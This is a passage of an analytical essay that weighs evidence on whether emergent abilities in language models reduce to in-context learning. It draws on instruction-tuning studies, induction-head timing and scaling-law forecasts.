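Premise 2 also covers instructions, because according to the reduction, an instruction-tuned model follows an instruction by the same mechanism it would use on examples. The objection therefore requires small models to be bad at using instructions as well as examples. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) provided the evidence that they are. It introduced FLAN, an instruction-tuned version of a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

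### Small models that got worse

Wei, Bosma and colleagues wrote instructions for 62 existing datasets and sorted the datasets into twelve types of task, such as translation and sentiment analysis. They left whole types out of the tuning and tested the model on those types without examples in the prompt. A model tested on natural language inference, for instance, was not tuned on any inference tasks, so a good score suggests that it can follow instructions in general.

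To see how size affects this, they tuned five models on about 40 tasks and held out natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and answering questions from memory for testing. Tuning substantially improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on the held-out tasks, but made the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse. They suggest that learning 40 tasks may use up a small model's entire capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions.

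FLAN seemed to use the instructions, not just benefit from practice on many tasks. When the researchers tuned the model on the same tasks without instructions, or with only the dataset's name in their place, it did much worse on held-out tasks.

*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) still says that models with 8 billion parameters or fewer do not show the gain, though it adds that much smaller models may be enough for some tasks, such as MMLU.

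### Small models that got better

Contrary evidence appeared soon after the FLAN paper. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter version. Tuning improved both models on types of task they had not seen, including natural language inference. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which has about 16 times as many parameters, on 9 of 11 datasets. T0's developers also gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for RTE, a two-way inference test. GPT-3 did little better than guessing on nine of them, with a median of 53 percent, so size alone had not made it reliable at following instructions.

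In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues cite T0 as a sign that such thresholds can fall.

T0's developers suggest two reasons why their small models improved and FLAN's did not. Their prompts were more varied, and T0 started from T5, an encoder-decoder model that had learned to fill in missing pieces of text before it learned to continue text. In an encoder-decoder model, one part reads the prompt and another writes the answer. FLAN is a decoder-only model, like GPT-3, in which a single network does both.

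Google's next instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM (2022), help to separate these explanations because they include both architectures. Google tuned them on 1,836 tasks. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) tuned their own copies of Flan-T5 by the same method and published scores before and after tuning. They tested the models on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, with five examples in each prompt, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks, with three.

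| Model | MMLU, before → after tuning | BIG-Bench Hard, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 80 million parameters | 26.7 → 28.7 | 26.7 → 29.1 |
| T5, 250 million | 25.7 → 35.6 | 27.7 → 30.3 |
| T5, 780 million | 25.1 → 44.7 | 27.7 → 34.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 25.3 → 50.3 | 27.4 → 40.2 |
| T5, 11 billion | 26.1 → 52.6 | 29.5 → 45.6 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 24.3 → 49.3 | 30.8 → 36.4 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 55.1 → 59.6 | 37.4 → 47.5 |
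| PaLM, 540 billion | 71.3 → 73.5 | 49.1 → 57.9 |

The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model gained 25 points on MMLU from instruction tuning, whereas FLAN's tuning made a model of the same size worse. PaLM is decoder-only, so a model this small does not need an encoder-decoder architecture to benefit. The larger and more varied set of tuning tasks more likely explains the contrast, although PaLM also differs from FLAN's base model and the two were tested differently.

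These tests are easier to pass than the one in the FLAN paper. The tuning data contained no MMLU questions but did contain other multiple-choice exam questions. Under Wei, Bosma and colleagues' rule, MMLU would not count as an unseen type of task, and some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The examples in the prompts also make it harder to tell how much the instruction helped. At 3 billion parameters, at least, the examples made little difference on MMLU. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Flan-T5 of that size scored 50.3 percent without examples and 52.4 percent with them.

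Longpre and colleagues also provide evidence against the capacity explanation. They tuned T5 models of five sizes on sets ranging from 8 tasks to the full collection. Performance on MMLU, which was held out of the tuning, kept rising with the number of tasks in every model except the smallest. If tuning tasks filled up a small model, adding more should soon have harmed its performance on held-out tasks. T5-Base, with about 250 million parameters, was still improving with more than 1,800 tasks, so it is hard to see how 40 could fill a model with 8 billion parameters. Capacity did seem to matter for tasks that were part of the tuning. Scores on those peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, though less in larger models.

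Instruction following therefore requires far fewer than 68 billion parameters, and fewer even than 8 billion. A weaker form of premise 2 still holds, because the smallest T5 model hardly benefited from tuning and the benefit grew with size, though gradually. If we plot tuned MMLU scores against the logarithm of parameter count and draw a straight line through the two smallest models, the line predicts 42.5 percent for the model with 780 million parameters, which scored 44.7. The line overestimates the larger models' scores because the gains level off.

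Differences in training can outweigh even this weaker dependence on size. *Model-Generated Pretraining Signals Improves Zero-Shot Generalization of Text-to-Text Transformers* (2023) lists an MMLU score of 37.5 percent for a model with 226 million parameters tuned on the tasks of T0++, an extended version of T0. The original T0++ has 11 billion parameters and scored 35.6 percent.

### GPT-J with examples and Flan-T5-large without

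If small models can follow instructions, the next question is whether they do it by in-context learning. Lu and colleagues think so because Flan-T5-large, without examples, solved much the same tasks as the base model GPT-J did with them. If instruction tuning had given Flan-T5-large a fundamentally different ability, they reasoned, the two sets of tasks should not overlap much. The models differed on only five of the 21 tasks:

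| Task | Which model beat guessing | How Lu and colleagues account for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu knowledge | GPT-J | The task tests recall, and GPT-J is larger |
| Codenames (picking words associated with a given word) | Flan-T5-large | The task depends heavily on instructions |
| Logical deduction | Flan-T5-large | The questions are phrased as instructions |
| Analytic entailment | GPT-J | The margin is only 5 percent on a two-way choice |
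| Implicatures | GPT-J | No specific reason; GPT-J scored 59 percent on a two-way choice |

These explanations are plausible, but Lu and colleagues gave them after seeing the results and did not look for similar accidents among the 16 agreements.

The overlap is more than chance would produce. If each model solved half of the tasks and their successes were unrelated, they would agree on ten or eleven of the 21 on average, and on 16 or more only about 1 percent of the time. But their successes would probably be related even if the mechanisms were different, since some tasks are harder than others.

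Lu and colleagues' comparison of Flan-T5-large with instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 has a similar problem. Flan-T5-large agreed with those models about as often as it did with a base model given examples. This could mean that all of them use in-context learning, or that how often they agree mostly reflects how hard the tasks are.

Ordinary training may also explain some of Flan-T5-large's performance. Zhou and colleagues say that GSM8K and Strategy QA, two of the 21 tasks, were in the collection used to tune Flan-T5. A model can beat guessing on a task it was trained on without any in-context learning, explicit or implicit.

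An older result fits Lu and colleagues' view better. Wei, Bosma and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped least when the task was already phrased as a sentence to complete. Their tuned model, FLAN, beat its untuned version on only three of seven such tasks. This is expected if tuning mainly helps a model understand what the user wants, but it does not show that the model then does the task as it would if given examples.

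### A dilemma about Flan-T5-large

Flan-T5-large follows instructions with only 770 million parameters, which poses a problem for both sides. If it does so through implicit in-context learning, then in-context learning needs far fewer parameters than the objector claims. If it does not, those who reduce emergent abilities to in-context learning lose their main evidence that it explains what instruction-tuned models can do.

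An objector who accepts that the implicit form works at this size can reply that following an instruction is easier than learning from examples. The instruction names a task that the model may already have learned. Working out an unfamiliar mapping from examples is harder, and the experiments with arbitrary labels suggest that size matters more there. Premise 2 could then still be true of learning new tasks from examples.

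This is a reasonable reply, but it narrows the objection. The reduction attributes the abilities of chat assistants to the implicit form. If a model with fewer than a billion parameters can use that form, the objector can no longer say that these abilities depend on a capacity that only large models have. T5 with 80 million parameters gained very little from tuning, so there may be a threshold below a billion, but one that low would not explain why GPT-3's arithmetic improved so much at 13 billion.

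Lu and colleagues could accept that something else explains Flan-T5-large's success and still deny that its abilities are emergent. If the model learned to do these tasks by training on similar ones, its abilities are not emergent by their own criterion. Its success would then be an exception to their reduction, but not evidence that reasoning emerges. They would, however, have to add ordinary training on tasks to their list of "in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge", which would no longer be complete.

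Their better reply is to withdraw the claim that Flan-T5-large is too small for explicit in-context learning. The claim rests on examples not improving the model's scores, which is weak evidence about size. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on different collections. With the 2022 Flan collection, which mixes prompts with and without examples, its score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 26.2 percent without examples to 39.3 percent with them. With the 2021 collection, it rose only from 28.1 to 28.3 percent. Since the model's size did not change, the difference must have come from the tuning. Flan-T5-large was tuned on the 2022 collection, so this does not explain why examples failed to help it, but it shows that a model can be large enough to use examples and still gain almost nothing from them.

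If Flan-T5-large does have the capacity for in-context learning, Lu and colleagues' explanation is consistent and premise 2 is less plausible. They could even keep a version of the original claim by distinguishing two steps, working out what the task is and then doing it. Working out the task from examples is hard, but tuning teaches the model to get it directly from an instruction. A small model might therefore fail with examples and succeed with an instruction, even though the task itself is the same.

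This would explain their remark that the implicit form uses the mechanism of in-context learning "in a different way", but there is no direct evidence for it. It also fits poorly with their statement that "a very large model" could fairly easily turn instructions into the form needed for in-context learning, since their main evidence comes from a small model.

### Comparing tuned models with their own base versions

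GPT-J and Flan-T5-large differ in so many ways that a better test would compare a model before and after tuning. Irina Bigoulaeva, Harish Tayyar Madabushi and Iryna Gurevych, who had all worked on the paper with Lu, did this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. They then compared the tuned models' scores without examples to the base models' scores with them. These are some of the results for the 13-billion model:

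| Task (score for guessing) | Relation to the tuning tasks | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (33) | Included | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| QNLI (50) | Similar | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| StoryCloze (50) | Similar | 50.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| Social IQA (33) | Unlike | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction (20) | Unlike | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (14) | Unlike | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

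Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between the tuned models' scores and the base models' scores with examples. The scores were closest on the BIG-bench tasks, which were unlike anything in the tuning data. They conclude that on those tasks the tuned models could solve only what the base models could solve with examples. They attribute the larger differences on other tasks to the tuning data. That data included SNLI, an inference test, so a large gain there is unsurprising. The gain on QNLI is harder to explain, because the tuned model had not trained on it and still scored about 10 points higher than the base model with examples. But the tuning did include other inference tasks, which probably helped.

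The correlation remains after correcting for some tasks being easier to guess. The correction is needed because two models that guessed every answer would both score about 50 percent on two-way tasks and 14 percent on seven-way ones, so their raw scores would correlate perfectly. When the guessing score is subtracted from the published averages for the 13-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation is still about 0.66 over 16 tasks.

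Even so, a correlation does not show that both versions use the same mechanism. A tuned model starts with its base version's weights, and so with everything that version learned from text. If a task requires knowledge that the text did not supply, both versions will fail, however differently they use their prompts. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the same training data limits both versions. This supports the reduction's claim that tuning does not create a new reasoning ability, but it would be true even if instruction following had nothing to do with in-context learning.

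The T5 results also show that tuned scores do not always follow the base model's few-shot scores. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, untuned T5 did no better than guessing on MMLU at any size, even with five examples, yet the tuned 11-billion-parameter version scored 52.6 percent. If tuning only gives a model access to its in-context learning, untuned T5 must already have had that ability even though its scores did not show it. This is possible, because T5's original training prepared it poorly to continue a series of questions and answers. The other possibility is that tuning added an ability that untuned T5 lacked.

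Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tuned models to write two worked examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. This raised the base model's score on Social IQA from 36.9 to 54.1 percent, so a model can learn to turn an instruction into useful examples. An ordinary instruction-tuned model writes no such examples, and whether it does something equivalent internally is unknown. One test would be to disable the function-vector heads that a base model relies on for few-shot tasks and see whether its tuned version can still follow instructions.

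## Whether the growth of in-context learning can be predicted

Lu and colleagues respond to the objection mainly by arguing that smaller models already have some in-context learning and that its growth is "thus predictable". That follows only if in-context learning in smaller models can be used to forecast it in larger ones. Among the GPT-3 models, a straight line through the smaller models' scores forecast larger models' performance almost perfectly on the cycled-letters puzzle but failed badly on three-digit addition.

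Lu and colleagues tested whether smaller models' results on tasks predicted davinci's, and in-context learning should have to pass the same test. A fair test is to fit a curve to smaller models and then check it on a larger one that was left out of the fit. Drawing a smooth curve through all the models afterwards isn't enough, because almost any set of rising scores will fit some curve.

### Six tasks in the Pythia models

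*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to support the defence. The team, which again included Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, used Pythia, a family of ten openly available models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved snapshots of each model at training steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousand steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

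Niu and colleagues designed six tasks and ran 1,000 prompts for each. In literal sequence copying, the prompt contains a sequence of random tokens, a target token, some unrelated tokens and then the first sequence again. The model has to produce the target, which it can't have memorised because the sequence is random. In token translation, the prompt gives pairs such as "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule; dog ->" and the model has to continue with "Hund". To do this, it has to use both the pattern in the prompt and vocabulary from training. Three of the other tasks also use random tokens, and in the sixth the model has to name a capital city after two countries have supposedly swapped capitals.

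Translation improved gradually over much of the training, but copying appeared abruptly between steps 512 and 1,000, or roughly 1 to 2 billion tokens. Niu and colleagues think this is the phase change that Olsson and colleagues found. They suggest that it may look abrupt because there are no snapshots between those steps. More snapshots might well show a slope, but it would be steep, since the interval is only 0.3 percent of the training. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump either, because the log-probability of the right token also rose suddenly, after a slight decline.

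The abrupt change was less uniform than it looked, because copying developed first for common tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token was from its number in the model's vocabulary, since the procedure that builds the vocabulary adds frequent strings first. At steps 64 and 512, the largest model got at most 0.8 percent of prompts right with the most common tokens and none with the others. The difference between common and rare tokens later narrowed but never disappeared, and it was about the same in all the models large enough to copy. So the largest model occasionally copied correctly before the jump, but nobody could have inferred from an accuracy below 1 percent that it was about to learn to copy.

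Niu and colleagues looked for a steadier indicator inside the model with 12 billion parameters. Its last layer produces a list of 5,120 numbers, which a final matrix converts into a score for each possible next token. They split this matrix into 5,120 independent directions and measured how strongly each one, on its own, favoured the right answer. The strongest direction peaked at about step 1,000. The number of directions that clearly favoured the answer peaked at about step 20,000 and then fell. Both curves had much the same shape on all six tasks, even though performance on the tasks developed very differently. Niu and colleagues describe the curves as a predictable reference for the sometimes abrupt growth of in-context learning. But the curves can't be used to predict when the model will learn copying or translation, because they have much the same shape for both. Niu and colleagues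 also measured them in only one model, so they provide no forecast for a larger one.

The evidence that in-context learning grows predictably with model size is a single fitted curve. Niu and colleagues plotted each model's best translation score during training against its number of parameters, *N*, and fitted a power law. They did not test the curve on a model size left out of the fit. The formula also can't be used as printed. It gives performance as −2.77 × 10⁻⁷ × *N*^0.6675, so performance would be negative and fall as models grow. The minus sign looks like a misprint, but without it the largest model would score about 1.5, which is impossible if a perfect score is 1. They report no such curve for the other tasks, and performance on the swapped capitals fluctuated during training.

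They also argue that in-context learning should count as predictable because it is detectable after only 1,000 training steps. Lu and colleagues made the same inference using model size instead of training time, and both inferences have the same gap.

The final scores on two of the tasks show how much predictability can vary even within one family of models. In the second task below, the model labels a sequence by which of two tokens it contains.

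| Parameters | Copying a random sequence | Labelling by content |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| 31 million | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 4.8% | 25.5% |
| 160 million | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| 410 million | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| 12 billion | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Labelling scores double with each of the first two increases in size, so someone who had tested only the three smallest models could have predicted about 51 percent for the fourth. They could not have predicted from the same models' copying scores that the fourth would reach 52 percent and the fifth 99. The labelling result may be less impressive than it looks, since guessing between the two labels would score about 50 percent, and the smaller models may only have been learning to answer with one of the labels.

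The jump in copying is odd because Olsson and colleagues found this ability in models with only two layers. The Pythia model with 70 million parameters forms induction heads, the mechanism for copying, yet it almost never ranks the right token first in this test. Finding a mechanism in a small model is therefore not enough to predict when a larger one will use it reliably.

### When induction heads form

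Researchers have had more success in predicting when induction heads form during training. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts this from the batch size, which is the number of stretches of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, and the context size, which is the length of each stretch in tokens. The number of training tokens needed before the heads form is proportional to the batch size to the power 0.63 times the context size to the power 0.38. Doubling the batch size therefore raises the number of tokens needed by about 55 percent, but the heads form after fewer adjustments because each one covers twice as much text.

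With Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. Niu and colleagues found that copying took off after step 512. This is reasonably consistent with the formula, since Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy starts to improve shortly after the heads appear.

Across 35 models, the correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. That figure overstates the formula's accuracy, because its constants were fitted to the same 35 models. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the timing for the other seven. The predictions usually accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the variation in timing (an *R*² of 0.8 to 0.9).

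This is a prediction for models left out of the fit, though the test did not specifically hold out the largest ones. Every model above 350 million parameters came from the Pythia family and used the same batch and context size, so the formula's dependence on those settings is untested in larger models. The formula may also be less accurate for large batches. According to the formula, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should reduce the number of adjustments by 40 percent, but in repeated runs it reduced them by only about 16 percent.

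Even a good formula for the typical model can be wrong about a particular one. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that started from different random parameters. They gave the models a prompt with a repeated sequence and found when in training the right next token became the most probable.

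Baherwani and colleagues found that all ten runs learned to continue the sequence at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The ability appeared abruptly and at widely varying times, though earlier on average in larger models. Pattern completion, another form of in-context learning, behaved similarly. These results don't necessarily contradict Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size doesn't affect when induction heads form, because that study looked mainly at the attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues looked at whether the model got a particular answer right, which may require several heads to work together.

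If two small models of the same size can differ in this way, a forecast for one model can only give a probability of success. That probability may rise smoothly with size even if each model either has the ability or lacks it. Most comparisons of model sizes, including GPT-3's, use only one training run per size, so chance could make a jump look sharper than it is or hide one.

### Formulas for examples and compute

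Researchers have also looked for scaling laws, formulas that relate performance to quantities such as compute or, in some laws for in-context learning, the number of examples in the prompt. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as if it starts with a set of possible tasks, gives each a probability and updates these probabilities after every example. Suppose the right task starts with a probability of 1 percent and each example is three times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. The probability rises to 8 percent after two examples, 45 percent after four and 88 percent after six. Performance can therefore improve quickly in the middle of the curve even though every example multiplies the odds by the same factor.

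Arora and colleagues tested their law on small transformers trained on artificial text. They fitted it to the first 5 percent of each curve and predicted the rest with a typical error of about 5 percent of the average value, compared with 6 percent for a power law. So they successfully forecast how more examples would affect an existing model. But they had to fit the law separately to each model, so it does not predict how well a larger model will learn. Only transformers with three or more layers learned this task in context, and the law gives no way to predict that from the models with one or two.

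A formula that includes both compute and context comes closer to what the defence needs. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, proposed

*P* = [1 − exp(−*A*(*C*/*C*₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−*B*(*n*/*n*₀)^β)] × *σ*.

*P* is the score, from 0 to 1. *C* is the compute used in training, and *n* is the length of the prompt in tokens, which increases with the number of examples. The first bracket grows with compute and the second with prompt length, and both level off at 1. *σ* is close to 1 if the prompt fits within the model's length limit and falls to 0 if the prompt is longer. The remaining symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of task.

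Montgomery and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using up to 511 examples per prompt. They then applied it to five models they had not used in the fit. The table gives the actual score minus the predicted one, in percentage points.

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²² | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
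| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 3.8 × 10²² | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 4.0 × 10²³ | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.2 × 10²³ | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

The result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model is the best evidence here that few-shot performance is predictable. That model was trained with more than five times as much compute as any model used to fit the formula, yet the formula's predictions for it were off by at most about 3 points. The other models come from different families, so their larger errors may reflect differences in training data and design. Some errors are also large relative to the predicted score. For the smallest Gemma model, the formula predicts an arithmetic score of at most about 10 percent, and the error is 6.6 points.

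But the formula is unsuited to testing whether in-context learning itself emerges, because it assumes no such emergence. It multiplies a term for compute by a separate term for prompt length, so going from two examples to twenty multiplies every model's score by the same factor, as long as the prompt fits in the context window. On LAMBADA, however, examples hurt the smallest GPT-3 model and helped the largest, and the formula could not have fitted both results. Its success with Llama 2 shows that the assumption works reasonably well among models that can already use examples, but the dispute is about models that can't.

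*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a more general study of benchmark scores, has a similar restriction. It predicted the accuracy of held-out models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit, with an average error below 3 points. However, the fit included only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. The result gives the defence some support, since a clear early trace can make a good forecast possible. But the fit leaves out the flat part of the curve, before the ability is clearly visible, where Wei and colleagues said extrapolation fails.

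No general law for in-context learning exists yet. *Context Scaling* (2026), a review, counts the work of Montgomery and colleagues among a few "restricted scaling laws". *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open problem how in-context learning depends on model size, context length and the number of examples.

### Early signs of harder forms

A change inside a model could also be used to forecast the ability, if it reliably preceded it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in *From Copying to Composition*, using a task about invented words. Each prompt defines endings for four properties, such as "-or" for big and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four possible combinations, and the model must supply the fourth. For many big wugs, a model that applies the definitions will answer "wug-or-nak", while one that copies from the most similar example, which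 describes one big thing, will answer "wug-or-um".

Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to different words to see which part of the prompt determined the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, the ending in the similar example had the most influence at first. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word in the question ("many") became more influential. Accuracy improved only much later. The model started to choose the right form more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could reliably write the form without being given options only at about 3.6 trillion.

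This is a promising warning sign but not yet a forecast. Of sixteen other series of training snapshots, only four ended clearly above chance. No series that stayed below chance kept the internal change, and the series that succeeded had all shown it by the time their accuracy passed chance. But in a larger OLMo-2 model the change appeared early and then briefly reversed, and in an older OLMo model the influence switched repeatedly and settled only after accuracy had begun to rise. Someone watching a new model would not know whether the first switch would last or how long afterward accuracy would improve.

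Model size was also a poor predictor. The Pythia model with 12 billion parameters favored the copied answer, while a Qwen model with 1.7 billion favored the one that followed the definitions. These models differ in training data as well as size, so size could still have an effect within one family. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Both could copy a repeated label at the earliest snapshots tested. By 630 billion training tokens, the larger one could also find the right label by matching the category of an item. The smaller one still could not after 4 trillion. Both models had the easier form of in-context learning, so this did not predict which would acquire the harder one. These results are preliminary, because each condition had only thirty prompts and the larger model was right about two thirds of the time.

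### Predictability of each form

Whether the growth of in-context learning can be predicted depends on what the term refers to. The table separates curves that describe models already measured from predictions tested on other models.

| What the model does | Curve drawn afterwards | Prediction tested on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a pattern | Regular for when the mechanism forms, but with a jump in accuracy between sizes | Good for when the mechanism forms, though the timing of correct answers varies between runs |
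| Predicts text better as the context grows | Almost flat across model sizes | Not formally tested, but a flat line is easy to extend |
| Does a familiar kind of task with examples | Smooth on many tasks | Often within a few points, with some large errors |
| Learns a new mapping from inputs to labels | Rises with size on some tasks, but from few sizes | None |
| Follows examples that contradict its training | Differs between model families | None |

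The last two rows matter most for the objection because size seemed to make the most difference for those forms. When context contradicts training, whether larger models follow it more or less depends on the test. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) fitted power laws to seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were less swayed by false statements in the prompt, though more swayed by random words. In the experiments with reversed labels, larger models were often more likely to follow examples that contradicted their training, so a researcher who had measured only the effect of false statements or only the effect of reversed labels would have predicted the other wrongly.

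The defence that in-context learning is "thus predictable" is therefore strongest for the forms that hardly grow with model size, and for familiar tasks once models clearly benefit from examples. For learning new mappings, predictability is still an assumption. But the objector can't claim that this form is unpredictable, because the lack of a successful forecast doesn't show that forecasting is impossible. To settle the matter, researchers would need to train several models at each of many sizes on the same data, predict from the smaller ones how well a larger one will learn arbitrary labels, and publish the prediction before training it.

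## Whether one growing capacity can explain many sudden abilities

Even a correct forecast of how well a larger model will learn arbitrary labels would not show which tasks the model could then do. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, a position paper by Claire Bonial, Melissa Torgbi and Harish Tayyar Madabushi, links the two by proposing that each task has a critical point, the level of in-context learning power needed to do it. In one of the paper's examples, the base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters is given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and answers 12, because each total in the examples is one too high. A more complicated rule would presumably need more powerful in-context learning, but the paper has no measure of that power or of how much of it a task needs.

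This is premise 1, that models succeed because they can learn in context, in a form definite enough to test.

### Steady growth and a sudden ability

Some invented numbers, which do not come from any real model, illustrate the account. Let *c* be a model's capacity for in-context learning, and suppose that it rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in parameters, from 2 at 1 billion to 3 at 10 billion and 4 at 100 billion. Let *d* be the demand that a task makes on this capacity. The chance of success is

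success = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(*c* − *d*))).

A model whose capacity equals the demand succeeds half the time.

| Demand of the task | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 3.5 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 4.5 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 5.5 | below 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.2% | 12% |

On the task with a demand of 3.5, the score rises from 0.2 percent to 12 percent and then to 88 percent. Capacity grows by the same amount at each step, but the ability seems to appear between 10 and 100 billion parameters. So evidence that in-context learning grows steadily does not rule out abilities that appear suddenly.

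The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* makes the same point with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Anyone can measure a hurdle before the athlete jumps, but most tasks have no equivalent measurement. The post concludes that even an exact forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks the model will solve.

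Suppose models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters each answer 100 questions on each of the last two tasks in the table. Both will probably score zero on both tasks. A model with a trillion parameters would get 88 percent on one task and 12 percent on the other, and nothing in the earlier results would have distinguished the two tasks. The relocation objection is hardest to answer in cases like this. Even if Lu and colleagues are entirely right that in-context learning grows predictably, developers would still not know what the next model will be able to do.

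The position is better for a task that researchers can already test. Rearranging the formula gives the demand from a single score *p*:

*d* = *c* − ¼ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

A success rate of 0.25 percent at 1 billion parameters implies a demand of 3.5, which is enough to predict the later jump. But this rate is hard to measure, because the model gets only one question in 400 right. Berti and colleagues describe a measure called PassUntil, which samples many answers until some are correct. PassUntil would not help much with multiple-choice questions. If guessing scores 25 percent, the same ability raises the score to about 25.2 percent, and it would take over 200,000 questions to tell that apart from luck. The calculation also assumes that *c* and the steepness of the curve are already known.

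Real scores do not always follow such a simple curve either. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first got worse and then better, while performance on easy ones improved, declined and improved again. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo use separate curves for easy and hard questions to predict this rise. Berti and colleagues point out that the method needs past results to establish which questions are hard, so it cannot be applied to an untried task.

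We may be able to tell something in advance about what a task demands. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many successive reasoning steps may need a number of layers at least proportional to the number of steps, and that answering questions from memory needs enough parameters to store the facts. Such reasoning can sometimes rank tasks by difficulty. Adding five-digit numbers should be harder than adding three-digit ones, and GPT-3 models did learn it at a larger size. But the ranking does not give the sizes at which the tasks become solvable.

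Experts have also misjudged what a task needs. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues note that PaLM later beat chance by being larger, without the major change of architecture that Brown's team had proposed.

### Abilities that appear at different sizes

Wei and colleagues list the smallest scale at which models had done better than chance on various tasks. These are their entries for few-shot prompting, apart from the many BIG-bench tasks, which they list separately:

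| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Relating words such as "left" to a grid drawn in text | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
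| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

If in-context learning emerged at one size and were all that these tasks needed, the abilities should have appeared together. But the model sizes at which they appeared differ by a factor of 76, and the compute by a factor of about 190. Differences in training data cannot explain all of this variation, because abilities also appeared at different sizes within the Gopher and GPT-3 families. Three of the GPT-3 abilities did appear together at 175 billion parameters, but the series has no model between 13 and 175 billion, so they may have emerged at different sizes within that gap.

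The table therefore rules out a single switch, but it is compatible with either one capacity that grows gradually and is needed in different amounts by different tasks, or several capacities that grow at different rates. One way to tell these apart is to compare how models rank on different tasks. If success depends on only one capacity, a model with more of it should do at least as well on every task as a model with less.

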